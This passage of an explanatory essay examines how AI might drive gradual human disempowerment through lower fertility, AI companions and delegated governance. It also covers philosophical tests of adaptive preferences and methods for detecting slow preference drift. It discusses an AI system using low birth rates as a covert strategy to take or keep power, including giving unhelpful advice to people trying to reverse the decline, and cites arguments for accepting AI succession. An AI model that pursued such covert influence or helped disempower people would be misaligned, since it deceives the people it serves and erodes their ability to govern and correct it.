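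The evidence on flexible work is better. *Work from Home and Fertility* (Davis, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers in 38 countries. Women had 0.32 more children over their lives if they and their partners both worked from home at least one day a week than if neither did. People who want large families may look for such jobs, so the researchers also asked American women aged 20 to 39 how many children they would plan to have if they permanently gained or lost the ability to work from home. Gaining it raised the number by 0.15, and losing it lowered the number by 0.10. A large US Census Bureau survey also shows a link between home working and births. If the link is causal, the lasting rise in home working after the pandemic added 68,000 US births in 2024, about 2% of the total.

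AI could give parents more or less of this freedom. Adserà cites research finding that people worked longer hours when AI made them more productive, partly because employers also used AI to monitor them.

Higher incomes would probably help some couples have children. Anelli and colleagues mention a study of the American fracking boom, which raised the incomes of less educated men and led to more births, though not to more marriages. Across whole countries, rising incomes have not had this effect. Geruso and Spears point out that families could live as well as people did in 1990, have as many children as people did then, and still have money left over, but most have chosen to use the extra income in other ways.

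AI might also help people have children later in life. Clinics already use it in fertility treatment, for example to choose which embryos to transfer. According to Hanson, about 2% of American children are born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF). If AI doubled that number and none of the extra children would have been born otherwise, a fertility rate of 1.60 would rise only to about 1.63. Technology that let women have children at 55 as easily as at 30 could matter far more, but it doesn't exist. It might also encourage people to wait, and some would then decide not to have children.

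AI could help people find partners as well as replace them. In the Match Group survey, about 64% of singles said AI helped them with dating profiles and conversations. Adserà cites a German study in which highly educated women were more likely to marry partners they had met online than those they had met elsewhere. Neither finding shows that AI leads to more marriages or births.

AI seems somewhat more likely to lower births than to raise them. Over the past century, parenthood became safer and in some ways easier, but careers, travel and entertainment also improved, and births fell. AI will probably improve both parenthood and its alternatives again. This is a guess from history, and cheap, trusted robot childcare could prove it wrong.

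### Ten generations below replacement

If fertility stays below replacement, the population shrinks by the same proportion in every generation. After *g* generations, a population that starts at *N* is roughly

*N* × (TFR ÷ 2.1)^*g*.

At a TFR of 1.4, for example, each generation is two-thirds as large as the one before. Starting from 8 billion people, and counting 30 years to a generation, the formula gives:

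| TFR | After 3 generations (90 years) | After 5 generations (150 years) | After 10 generations (300 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 5.0 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 1.4 | 2.4 billion | 1.1 billion | 140 million |
| 1.0 | 860 million | 200 million | 5 million |
| 0.7 | 300 million | 33 million | 140,000 |

Small differences in fertility compound over generations. If AI lowered the world's TFR from 1.6 to 1.4 and it stayed there, the population after ten generations would be about a quarter of what it would have been without AI.

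The formula treats everyone alive as a single generation, so it leaves out the decades of growth that the UN still expects. Fuller projections follow people of each age separately. *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) uses this method and has fertility fall gradually to 1.35. The population then falls to 10 million in 2549, compared with about 2480 under the formula. In the paper's more extreme scenario, with a long-run rate of 0.6, the dates are 2273 and about 2186. The formula's dates are therefore 70 to 90 years too early, but the two methods agree closely on the speed of the decline once it is under way.

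Longer lives would also delay the decline. If people lived to 160 instead of 80, about twice as many would be alive for the same number of births. At a TFR of 1.4, this would put off each stage of the decline by about 50 years. If people stopped dying altogether, the population could not shrink. Its growth would level off, because when each generation is two-thirds the size of the last, all the generations together never add up to more than three times the first.

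The largest uncertainty is whether fertility would stay low for centuries. High-fertility groups such as the Amish might eventually reverse the decline, if enough of their children stayed in the group. But no country has yet recovered from very low fertility. Geruso and Spears looked at 27 countries where women born in some year from 1950 onward averaged fewer than 1.9 children, and no later cohort in any of them has averaged more than two. They cite a forecast that gives a 90% chance of world fertility staying below replacement until 2300.

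Hanson suggests that a shrinking economy could eventually make people poor enough to have larger families again. Dougan doubts that people would become that poor, because machines would keep them comfortable as their numbers fell. If he is right, AI could prolong the population decline by preventing the hardship that might have ended it, even without making anyone want fewer children.

### Is Kak's forecast plausible?

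Kak said unnamed demographers were suggesting that AI could reduce the world's population to as low as 100 million "in 2300 or 2380". To fall from 8 billion to 100 million by 2300, each generation would have to be about 62% as large as the one before, which means a TFR of 1.3. To reach 100 million by 2380, the TFR would have to be 1.45. Rich countries now average about 1.4. If the whole world had that rate and AI had no effect on births, the formula gives about 190 million people in 2300.

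The forecast looks harder to reach after accounting for the population growth still to come. If the population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, as the UN projects, the total fertility rate would have to average about 1.1 for the population to fall to 100 million by 2300, or 1.3 for it to fall that far by 2380. The world rate is now a little above 2.2, so the forecast is possible, but fertility worldwide would have to fall by 40–50% and stay that low for centuries. Kak did not estimate how much of this decline AI would cause, and he said he was not claiming that current trends would continue.

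Some extinction forecasts require implausibly low fertility. According to New Scientist's *Feedback* (2025), the demographers David Swanson and Jeff Tayman predicted human extinction by 2339 by extending the fall in fertility between 2019 and 2024. For a population of 8 billion to die out by then, world fertility would have to average about 0.24 children per woman, less than a third of South Korea's current rate.

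### Would low fertility work as a strategy?

Even a complete end to births would reduce the population slowly. About 60 million people die each year, so if births stopped tomorrow, roughly 7.6 billion people would still be alive in ten years. AI spreads much faster. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by mid-2026, about an eighth of a generation later, Axios reported that 74% of the singles in Match Group's survey used it.

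People can also lose influence without any change in their numbers. A government can hand its benefit decisions to an AI system in a single budget year, and a company can automate a department even faster. If gradual disempowerment happens nearly as fast as people have taken up chatbots, it could be well advanced before falling births shrink the population by even a tenth.

The demographic route is quite plausible as an unplanned outcome. Fertility is already low across most of the world, and AI would only have to lower it a little further or stop it from recovering. Population would fall slowly, which leaves time to respond, but governments have not yet found a response that works.

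Lowering birth rates looks like a weak deliberate strategy for an AI system that wanted land and energy. The system would have to keep fertility low in nearly every culture for centuries, because one large group that escaped its influence could grow to replace the others. Governments already watch birth registers closely and would see the results every year. An AI system that could control human culture so thoroughly for so long would probably have easier ways to get what it wanted.

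The strategy has some advantages for an AI system that can wait a long time. It would break no laws, and it would be hard to prove because births were falling anyway. The system might not need to promote small families, since it could let the decline continue and give unhelpful advice to anyone who tried to reverse it. The strategy is therefore a poor way to take power, but a system might use it to keep power once people had lost most of their influence.

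### What fewer people would mean for human influence

Economists mostly expect a smaller population to be poorer, even per person. Geruso and Spears argue that people in a small society can specialise less, so it might still make toasters but struggle to develop a new vaccine. A smaller population also has fewer new ideas, and unlike most goods, everyone can use an idea without using it up. Builders, for example, have relied on Pythagoras' theorem for thousands of years.

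Charles Jones has shown that growth could stop if ideas come only from people and the population keeps shrinking. In a simple version, each generation produces ideas in proportion to its size, and the first produces 900. At a TFR of 1.4, the next would produce 600 and the one after that 400, and the total would never exceed 2,700, however long humanity lasts. The real outcome could be worse, because small societies may also forget things that nobody has time to learn.

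Geruso and Spears' third reason is that some costs are the same however many people share them. Deflecting an asteroid costs a small population as much as a large one. If everyone had the same income, a tax of 0.1% on 10 billion people would raise twice as much as a tax of 50% on 10 million.

These dangers depend on very small populations, which are a long way off. Astral Codex Ten's *Slightly Against Underpopulation* points out that in 2100 there should still be 50% more East Asians than in 1920, when Westerners worried about how many there were. The argument about ideas also assumes that only people can come up with them. In 2023 Geruso and Spears, like Hanson, worried that the number of scientists might shrink before machines could replace them, which now looks much less likely.

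If machines do take over the research, a smaller population could stay rich and discoveries could continue, but people would contribute little to either. The economic problem Geruso and Spears describe would mostly disappear, but human influence would shrink for the reasons Kulveit and colleagues give.

Ageing could affect human influence much sooner than the fall in numbers would. At a TFR of 1, four grandparents have two children and one grandchild between them, so within about sixty years a country has few young people to care for the old or pay for their pensions. Its government and older voters would both have a strong reason to want machines to do both. A country could come to depend on AI this way while it still had tens of millions of people.

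## When is a changed preference a loss rather than a free choice?

If machines came to look after older voters and run their country, the voters who wanted this would be getting what they asked for. The same would be true of people who had come to want fewer children, or no human partner, and got their wish. If these people sincerely say that nothing is wrong, anyone who disagrees needs a standard other than their current preferences. Philosophers have proposed several, and three imaginary cases show how they differ.

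- Rosa grew up in a village where girls left school at 12, and she expected to have five children, as her mother did. Then a secondary school opened nearby. She became a pharmacist, has one child at 42, and is glad of it.
- Martin wanted to marry. After several years of dates that went nowhere, he began spending his evenings with an AI companion. It suits him so well that he has stopped dating.
- A town votes to let an AI system set its budget and decide on building permits. The results are good, and people enjoy not having to argue about drains. Twenty years later they still vote for it, but hardly anyone in the town knows how to draw up a budget.

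### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), took the fox as his model of an adaptive preference, which people develop by adjusting to a restricted set of options. He was criticizing the utilitarian idea that a society does well if it satisfies people's wants. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he could not have them, yet by the utilitarian standard he loses nothing by being kept from them. If people's wants adapted without limit, any treatment would satisfy them, so nobody could use their satisfaction to decide how to treat them.

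Elster does not object to character planning, in which people who know their options are limited deliberately learn to like what they can have. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster does not fully explain how this differs from the fox deciding that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox's adjustment is unconscious, but that alone cannot be the difference, since people also become hungry or sleepy without deciding to, and nobody thinks this makes them less free. Colburn argues that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, meaning that they have an explanation the person cannot be aware of. The fox, for example, could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if he admitted that he thought so because he couldn't reach them.

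Rosa is almost the opposite of the fox, because her preferences changed when her options grew. Martin looks more like the fox, at least if he decided that human partners were too much trouble after he failed to find one. In research reviewed by Chen and Hiniker, loneliness and dissatisfaction with human relationships were among the main reasons people turned to AI companions. Others were curious or wanted company with less at stake. A man who had plenty of dates and still preferred the companion would not be adapting his preferences to a lack of options.

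The townspeople also differ from the fox, because they had power and gave it away. Their children might be like the fox, since they will grow up with no say over the budget and may conclude that it is boring.

### What people are still able to do

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worry less about how a preference arose than about the life it leads people to accept. People in bad circumstances can learn to be content with them, and then feel better than those circumstances warrant, according to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Sen and Nussbaum therefore look at capabilities, meaning what a person is really able to do or be. For example, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but the person fasting could choose to eat. Nussbaum lists capabilities she thinks every society should secure, including being able to take part in political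 decisions.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies their approach to AI. An AI system acting for someone could pursue exactly what that person asked for while gradually reducing their ability to ask for anything else. Satisfying a preference the system had induced would then not amount to flourishing. The paper asks whether people have real options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can revise their aims, and help govern the systems that structure their choices.

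By this standard Rosa has gained, provided she could have had more children if she had wanted them. Martin can still date, although he is getting out of practice. The town has lost something important, because it could hardly take its budget back even if it wanted to. The townspeople might reply that they never valued being able to draw up a budget, and ask who decided it belonged on the list. Nussbaum's approach needs an answer to that, and people disagree about what a good life requires.

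### Wanting what one wants

Under Harry Frankfurt's theory, the person whose preference changed judges whether the change is a loss. In his 1971 essay, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, he points out that people have desires about their own desires. For example, someone who wants a cigarette may also wish that this craving did not move them to smoke.

Frankfurt imagines three addicts with equally strong cravings for a drug. One hates his craving, fights it and always loses. Another, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, never considers whether he wants to have the craving. The third is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thinks this willing addict takes the drug freely, even though his will is not free because he would take it whatever he thought of the craving.

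In a footnote to the essay, Frankfurt supposes that someone else deliberately got the willing addict addicted, and concludes that both that person and the addict may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. So under Frankfurt's theory, Martin would be acting freely even if a company had engineered his attachment, as long as he was happy to have it.

Rosa and Martin both endorse what they want, but Martin's endorsement may depend on a mistake about who has control. One participant in *The Real Her?* (2025), a study of what young adults think of AI partners, liked having "full control" over the relationship. But the company that runs the companion also has a good deal of control. Participants in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) felt that their companions had less autonomy after ChatGPT moved to a new model, almost as if the company were silencing the companions. Many of the townspeople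 may be wantons about politics, having never asked themselves whether they want to be people who don't care who governs them.

Endorsement can also come from the same source as the desire. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to be obedient. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but also wants to be rid of such disobedient desires. A theory based on endorsement counts her obedience as her own, although her rebellion seems at least as much hers.

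Some philosophers ask instead what people would want if they were calm, fully informed and under no pressure. Franklin and colleagues reply that preferring calm reflection is itself a preference about preferences, and that some people feel most themselves when emotional.

### How the desire arose

John Christman thinks a desire's history matters, because conditioning can give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires that all come from the person who conditioned them. In Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he notes that even a whole life can be coherently manipulated. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. In plainer words, a desire is a person's own if:

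1. they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention;
2. their lack of resistance did not come from something that inhibits self-reflection;
3. their reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Suppose Martin found out that the company had trained his companion to make people reluctant to log off. If he would have resisted had he known this at the time, his desire to spend time with it is not his own, even if he is content now. If he would not have minded, the desire may be his own.

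The town would probably meet Christman's conditions, because each transfer of power was small and public, and voters had little reason to resist any of them. The original voters might well have refused if someone had proposed all twenty years' changes at once, but the conditions concern the process as it happened, and slow drift seldom includes a single change large enough for people to resist.

The second condition is also hard to check if people reflect with the help of the AI system that influenced them. A townsperson who asks it whether the town has become too dependent may get an honest answer, but few people there can still tell whether it is honest.

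Christman accepts that his conditions could allow some strange arrangements. He can imagine somebody autonomously wanting to make choices through any process that a critic says destroys autonomy. A town that knowingly asked an AI system to make its citizens less interested in politics might therefore meet his conditions.

### Influence that bypasses judgement

Theories of manipulation concern how an influence affects a person's judgement. Franklin and colleagues cite Cass Sunstein's view that an attempt to change behaviour is manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. A doctor who explains the risks of smoking engages that capacity, whereas a subliminal message does not.

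Franklin and colleagues use two further kinds of preference in their own distinction between permissible preference change and manipulation. Meta-preferences are about which preferences to have, and "preference-change preferences" are about how one acquires them. Someone might be happy to become a jazz lover by listening to a lot of jazz but not by hypnosis, even though the resulting taste would be the same. Franklin and colleagues favour influences that are not manipulative, are meant to serve the person's interests and help them towards their own goals.

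The part about goals would be too strict if it ruled out giving people new ones. Rosa's school, for example, did not help her have five children. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools try to teach fairness and self-control, and health services try to change what smokers want. They think influence can be acceptable if people endorse it on reflection, with good information and protection against manipulation.

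People's approval afterwards is not enough to show that they changed their preferences freely. Richard Thaler and Sunstein propose that a nudge is acceptable "as judged by themselves", meaning that people are happy with both the influence and the result once they know how it worked. Richard Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) gives a counterexample. Someone is firmly opposed to adopting a child, but a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make them do it. They come to love the child so much that they are glad when they learn what the government did.

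Martin might be just as grateful to a companion that secretly discouraged him from dating, because he would be judging its method by preferences that the method had given him.

Rosa's teachers and employer seem to have left her judgement intact or improved it. The AI system in the town may also have won its votes honestly, by running the town well. If so, it has manipulated nobody, and a theory of manipulation gives no grounds for objection.

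### Earlier and later selves

Pettigrew asks when people must endorse a changed preference for it to count as a free choice. If it is enough to endorse the preference while they have it, a willing addict's desire for the drug counts. Requiring them to have endorsed it beforehand would rule out the preferences of many devoted parents, who would have rejected those preferences before they had children.

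In Derek Parfit's best-known case of this kind, as *Parfit and the Russians* describes it, a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise not to consent. Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) adds that he asks her to regard any later self without these ideals as corrupted, and to think of the man she married as having ceased to exist. In its account, he changes his mind years later and releases her from the promise, but she believes that the man she made it to is gone and that the man in front of her therefore cannot release her.

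Parfit (1973) distinguishes two psychological relations between earlier and later parts of a life. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering a day or carrying out an intention. Continuity is a chain of such links. A man may remember nothing of a day forty years ago, but on each day since then he remembered the day before. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit thinks that past commitments bind people less when connectedness is weak. This view favours the older Russian, but weak connectedness is also his wife's reason for refusing him.

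The townspeople are closely connected to who they were last year and much less to who they were when they first voted. Some of those first voters have died, and their children never made the choice.

Pettigrew's preferred approach to decisions is to average the values of a person's different selves. Suppose that Martin at 30 values a marriage at 10 and life with a companion at 2, while at 45 he values them at 3 and 8. If the younger self's share of the weight is *w*, the totals are

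marriage: 10*w* + 3(1 − *w*)

companion: 2*w* + 8(1 − *w*).

With equal weights, marriage scores 6.5 and the companion scores 5. If the younger Martin gets only 30% of the weight, the companion scores 6.2 and marriage scores 5.1. The disagreement is therefore about *w*, which the formula cannot set, and each Martin has an interest in its value. The two Bobs in the Dynamic Reward MDP were in the same position.

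### Where the tests disagree

| Test | Rosa | Martin | The town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they adapt to fewer options? | No, she had more | Yes, if he had given up hope | No, but their children may |
| What can they still do? | More than before | Date, with less practice | Much less than before |
| Do they endorse the desire? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they have thought about it |
| Would they have resisted its development? | Probably not | Perhaps, if he had known how the company trained it | Probably not |
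| Did anything bypass their judgement? | No | Possibly | Not if good results won the votes |
| Would the earlier self have agreed? | Perhaps not | No | Perhaps not to all twenty years at once |

Rosa does well in every row except the last, and few people would let her 12-year-old self overrule her for that reason. Whether Martin's changed preference is a loss or a free choice depends largely on how the company designed and trained his companion, which he has no way of knowing.

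Of the three cases, the town is the closest to gradual disempowerment, yet by most of the tests there is little wrong with it. Those tests check whether each person's desire is their own, and it may well be. But the townspeople have lost their collective ability to govern themselves. The capability approach shows this loss most clearly because it covers what people can do as well as what they want.

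### Low fertility as liberation

The idea that people adapt their wants to their options can help defend small families. Where girls left school early, married young and could not get contraception, many women who wanted six children were adjusting to almost the only life available. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist scholarship for the general point that unequal power shapes what people want from work and care, and that nobody should therefore take such preferences at face value. Once women could study and earn, many wanted smaller families, as one would expect if the earlier preference had been adaptive. Other births had never been wanted. On this reading, women's lack of power helped keep birth rates high, and rates fell partly because women gained some power.

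This argument is convincing about Rosa and much of the past century, but less so about couples who stop at one child because of the rent or because employers penalise mothers. They may have more options than their grandparents in most respects, but fewer over how many children to have. Even Rosa might have wanted a second child if her job had made it easier to have one.

The history of women's education doesn't automatically show that a fertility decline caused by AI would be a free choice. Suppose AI companions lowered a country's fertility rate from 1.6 to 1.4 by making human partners seem like hard work. Women would not have gained schooling, income or control over pregnancy from the change. The decline could still be a free choice, but the argument for that would have to be based on how the companions worked.

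### Could a peaceful loss of power be good?

Matthew Barnett argued for accepting disempowerment in a January 2025 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He compared humanity to the aristocracy, which lost relative power in the industrial revolution. Few people regret this, since aristocrats did not necessarily become poorer and most other people became better off. He thinks humans and AI systems could likewise both gain from trade. AI systems may also be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Just as parents let children grow up and pursue their own goals, Barnett would let AI systems pursue theirs, as long as they did so peacefully and lawfully.

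In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett calls it largely arbitrary to put human values ahead of AI values. Unlike some successionists, he does not welcome the end of humanity. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he writes that human extinction would be a devastating tragedy but would not destroy all future value if an AI civilisation carried on.

Another forum user, Ian Turner, asked what people would have left to trade once machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that people would own land, businesses and investments, and could live on them as retirees do now. He said the law could protect people, just as it protects each individual today from the far greater power of everyone else. Turner doubted that law would restrain superintelligent AI, since chimpanzees could not have made a law to keep humans out of their forests. He also asked whether AI systems would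 earn more on their capital than people did, in which case the AI systems would eventually own nearly all capital.

A small calculation shows how both men could be right. Suppose humans start with 90% of all capital and earn 4% a year, while AI systems earn 6%, and everyone reinvests everything. After about 115 years, the AI systems own more than half of all capital, but humans are about 90 times richer than when they started. Humans would have lost relative power while living very comfortably. They would stay comfortable only if the law remained in force and the AI systems did not bid up the price of land and energy faster than human wealth grew.

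Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that the best future is one in which humans do not make most high-stakes decisions, because AI systems could become wiser, more virtuous and much faster than people. Most future minds may also be digital, and a government of only humans would give them no say. Voters already hand power to representatives, and each generation hands it to the next without knowing what the next will value. On this view, people could keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of space.

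The proposal requires the AI systems to be aligned, coherent, highly intelligent, good at philosophy, tested on less important decisions, and still willing to change their values. This is a far more careful transfer of power than the town's, but none of these conditions requires that people be able to take the decisions back. If people had misjudged how good the AI systems were at philosophy, they would have to rely on those systems to notice and correct the mistake.

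### Keeping the ability to change course

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the essay series from which Bentham's Bulldog takes part of the argument, lists permanent disempowerment beside extinction among the catastrophes to avoid. Permanence is important because if the townspeople could take back their budget whenever they liked, it would matter much less whether they were right to give it up. Nobody would need to settle whether the earlier or later voters had the better values, because the later voters could still act on either set of values.

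The same reasoning applies to values that nobody has thought of yet. Bentham's Bulldog argues that locking in today's values would be as frightening as if some past society had locked in its own. That is also a reason for people to keep enough influence to act on what they learn later, though they would not need to stay in control forever. Barnett could accept much of this argument, since a peaceful transfer that turned out badly for AI systems would need correcting too.

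Reversibility can only be part of the test of whether a choice was free. Rosa will soon be too old to have another child, and a woman with five children cannot go back to having one, but neither has lost her freedom just by making a lasting choice. A population, however, can choose again through its younger members if they still have the means. They need partners who want children and homes with room for them, just as the town needs people who understand budgets.

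Keeping a choice open also has drawbacks. One commenter on Barnett's posts argued that even people who would welcome an AI civilisation should want a pause to study what kind of AI systems they were building. Barnett replied that a ten-year delay to major medical discoveries could contribute to about a billion premature deaths, and that enforcing a pause would require extensive surveillance and coercion.

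The town's version would be less demanding. The town could require its citizens to draw up the budget themselves one year in five, so that some of them always knew how. Most would find this a nuisance, and the budget would probably be worse that year. Pettigrew describes a difficulty with this kind of rule: binding their future selves helps people get what they want now, but it removes an option they would choose later, and many theorists think this makes the later self less autonomous. Voters who adopted the budget rule today would do much the same to later voters, who might prefer to leave every budget to the AI system and never want the power back.

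## How could slow drift in preferences be detected?

The town that handed over its budget could have changed course at any election if enough voters had noticed where it was heading. To respond to preference drift, people have to notice that preferences are changing, find out whether AI is the cause, and judge whether the change is unwelcome. These tasks need different evidence. A survey might show that fewer people want children without explaining why. If an experiment showed that a chatbot changed people's minds, it might still not show whether they lost anything.

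### One point a year

Suppose 80% of young adults want children, and the share falls by one percentage point a year. Every year a statistics office puts the question to a new random sample of 1,000 of them. Each result will be a little too high or too low by chance, and the standard error measures how large such errors typically are. For the difference between two surveys of *n* people, it is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*],

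where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. With shares of 80% and 79%, the standard error is about 1.8 points. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they trust it, so one year's fall is invisible. In nearly three years out of ten, the survey would even show a rise.

After ten years the share has fallen 10 points to 70%, a drop of about five standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. But an office that compared each survey only with the previous one could report no significant change nearly every year and miss the decline. Fitting a line through all eleven surveys would give even stronger evidence, with an estimated decline of nearly eight standard errors. To detect a single year's fall, the office would have to question about 13,000 people every year.

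The office could instead follow the same 1,000 people as a panel. If 3% of them stopped wanting children in a year and 2% started, the standard error of the change would be only 0.7 points. However, people in a panel get older, and many change their minds about children for ordinary reasons. If Inglehart is right that people form their values early in life, a panel of adults could also miss most of the drift, because it would happen among people too young to have joined. The office would have to keep adding 18-year-olds.

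The question also has to stay the same. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people's answers depended on the order of the questions, and on whether they had to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A question that is always biased in the same way can still show a trend. If the office rewords it in year five, the answers might jump by several points, and nobody could tell how much of the jump came from a change in preferences.

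Surveys of ideal family size usually leave out what children cost. A statistics office could instead describe a couple's rent, income and free time, and ask whether respondents would have a second child in that position. If it used the same description every year and fewer people said yes each time, that would be better evidence of changed preferences than a fall in births.

### When almost everyone uses AI

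Researchers could study the effects of television and the iPhone by comparing places that had them with places that did not yet. With AI, that comparison is disappearing. Zhao and colleagues warn that as the number of non-users shrinks, it will become harder to study AI's effects by introducing it to people who don't use it. The remaining non-users will also be unusual. If Amish teenagers want more children than other teenagers do, for example, the difference may have little to do with AI.

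Non-users also live and work among users. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) had this problem when it compared academics who wrote with AI to those who did not, because some of the non-users had collaborators who used it. Dropping those non-users left people who were probably less well connected in general, which could have affected their careers in other ways.

Preferences could spread from users to non-users too. Suppose AI lowers the share of people who want children by 10 percentage points among users, and by 6 points among non-users, who copy their friends. If 90% of people use AI, the overall share falls by 9.6 points, but comparing users with non-users would show a difference of only 4 points.

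Choosing the users at random would not fix this. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) describes Hudgens and Halloran's 2008 remedy of randomising groups as well as individuals. Researchers might give an AI tutor to 80% of pupils in some schools and 20% in others, choosing both the schools and the pupils at random. They could then compare the pupils without a tutor in the two sets of schools to see how much of the tutor's influence arrived through classmates.

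### Substitutes for a world without AI

When a company releases a product in one place before another, researchers could use difference-in-differences, as they did with television, to estimate the effect of getting the product earlier. With this method they cannot estimate the effect of having the product for twenty years, because the comparison ends when the later place gets it too.

The gap between releases may also be too short. Suppose a company releases an AI companion in one region six months before another, and the companion causes the whole one-point-a-year drift. The regions would then differ by half a point. For that difference to equal two standard errors, researchers would need to survey about 100,000 people in each region before the first release and another 100,000 in each afterwards.

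Companies can run much longer comparisons themselves by withholding a feature from a random group of users, called a holdout. Facebook had kept ads out of the news feeds of 0.5% of its users, about 14.5 million people, for more than nine years when Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used this holdout in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* to study whether ads made Facebook less valuable to people. They surveyed about 53,000 users, a third of them from the holdout, and offered them money to leave Facebook for a month. Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?* (2026) reports that the median price was $31.04 among users who saw ads and $31.95 among those who did not.

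An AI company could likewise withhold a chatbot's memory or affectionate manner from a holdout group. A survey as large as Facebook's could detect a one-percentage-point difference in the share of users who want children. But a holdout can only identify the effect of the withheld feature. People in the group can still use a rival's chatbot, and all their friends may have the full version, so the holdout could show no difference even if AI had changed everybody.

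The company also decides whether to continue the research and publish the results. According to Reuters' *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), Meta found in 2020 that people who quit Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Filings in a lawsuit by American school districts allege that Meta then stopped the research. LegalReader quotes Meta's reply that the study was a pilot and ended because researchers could not overcome expectation effects, in which people feel different because they expect to.

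Independent researchers can pay people to stop using ChatGPT, as Zhao and colleagues did for two weeks. Loneliness fell more among people who had started using it earlier, but how long they used it each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may become a deeper part of people's routines over the years, which would be a reason to worry about slow effects. The result may also reflect other differences between early adopters and later ones.

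Abstaining can only reveal effects that wear off. If AI had permanently lowered someone's desire to have children, two weeks without it would change nothing, and the result would look the same as if AI had never affected them. Longer trials would be difficult. A fifth of the participants dropped out of the two-week trial, and 19% of those who finished had used AI at least once when they were not supposed to. At the same $40 a week, keeping 1,000 people off AI for a year would cost about $2 million.

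Whole communities that abstain from AI are useful for comparison because their members' friends abstain too. These communities differ from everyone else in so many ways that only their trends are informative. If the wish for children fell as fast among them as elsewhere, AI would be a less likely cause.

A long panel study that starts early can show whether people's preferences changed before or after they took up AI, but it cannot rule out that something else, such as a divorce, led to both. The same limit applies to *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), which followed people for a year and examined how their earlier reasons for using AI were associated with later problems. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that it also applies to the results for the heaviest users in the trial by Fang and colleagues.

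Panels are still worth starting now, because nobody can create early records later. A panel of today's young children could record what they valued before they began asking chatbots for advice, which a panel started in ten years probably could not do.

Researchers could also randomise how people use AI, so that nobody has to go without it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned people to share an emotional experience with a human or a chatbot, after asking which they preferred. Five minutes with the chatbot made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had preferred a human. In a 28-day study with 981 people, daily conversations with AI also shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

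This is some of the most direct evidence that AI can change a preference, and it links the change to one kind of conversation. But everyone in the 28-day study used AI, so the study cannot show how their preferences would have changed without AI. The study also measured whom people wanted to confide in, which could change a lot without affecting whether they wanted a partner or children.

Simulated users can't replace real ones because, as Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements*, simulations become unrealistic over long periods and cannot reveal risks missing from the simulating model's training data. A convincing case that a product had shifted preferences would probably need several kinds of evidence from real people. For example, the desire to have children might fall first where the product arrived first, fall less in a holdout group, and, among people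 surveyed repeatedly, fall only after they had started using the product.

### A budget for influence

Even if researchers proved that AI had caused a change, people would still disagree about whether it was unwelcome, since the philosophical tests give conflicting answers. Kanwal and Tran suggest a rule that depends on the size of the change. Their "bounded influence" proposal compares a person's expected preferences under an AI system with what they would have been under a baseline, such as a system that intervenes as little as possible. At each time *t*,

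gap(*t*) = distance between preferences with the AI system and preferences under the baseline.

The designers then set two limits:

gap(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every step

gap(0) + gap(1) + … + gap(*T*) ≤ *B*.

Here *δ* is the largest gap allowed at any one step, and *B* is the limit for the whole period. If preferences are represented as a distribution, one possible measure is the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share of answers that would have to move by how far they would have to move. For a yes-or-no question, it is the difference between the two shares of "yes" answers.

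The proposal is about one person, but the survey can illustrate it. Suppose the share who want children would have stayed at 80% without AI and falls by one point a year with it. The designers set *δ* at 12 points and *B* at 40.

| Year | Gap from the baseline | Sum of gaps so far | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| 8 | 8 | 36 | Yes |
| 9 | 9 | 45 | No, over the budget |
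| 10 | 10 | 55 | No, over the budget |

Each year's change is within the limit of 12, but the total change exceeds it in year nine. Kanwal and Tran describe the limit on each step as a way to control the speed of change, but their formula measures the distance from the baseline rather than from the year before. This is more useful, because a rule that only limited each year's change to two points would allow a drift of one point a year to continue forever.

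However, a single five-point shift that lasts uses up another five points of the budget every year, so it also fails in year nine. Over a long enough period, any lasting influence would break the rule, including that of a school like Rosa's. Averages can also hide influence. If an assistant pushed half its users towards larger families and the other half equally far towards smaller ones, the average would stay the same and the gap would be zero.

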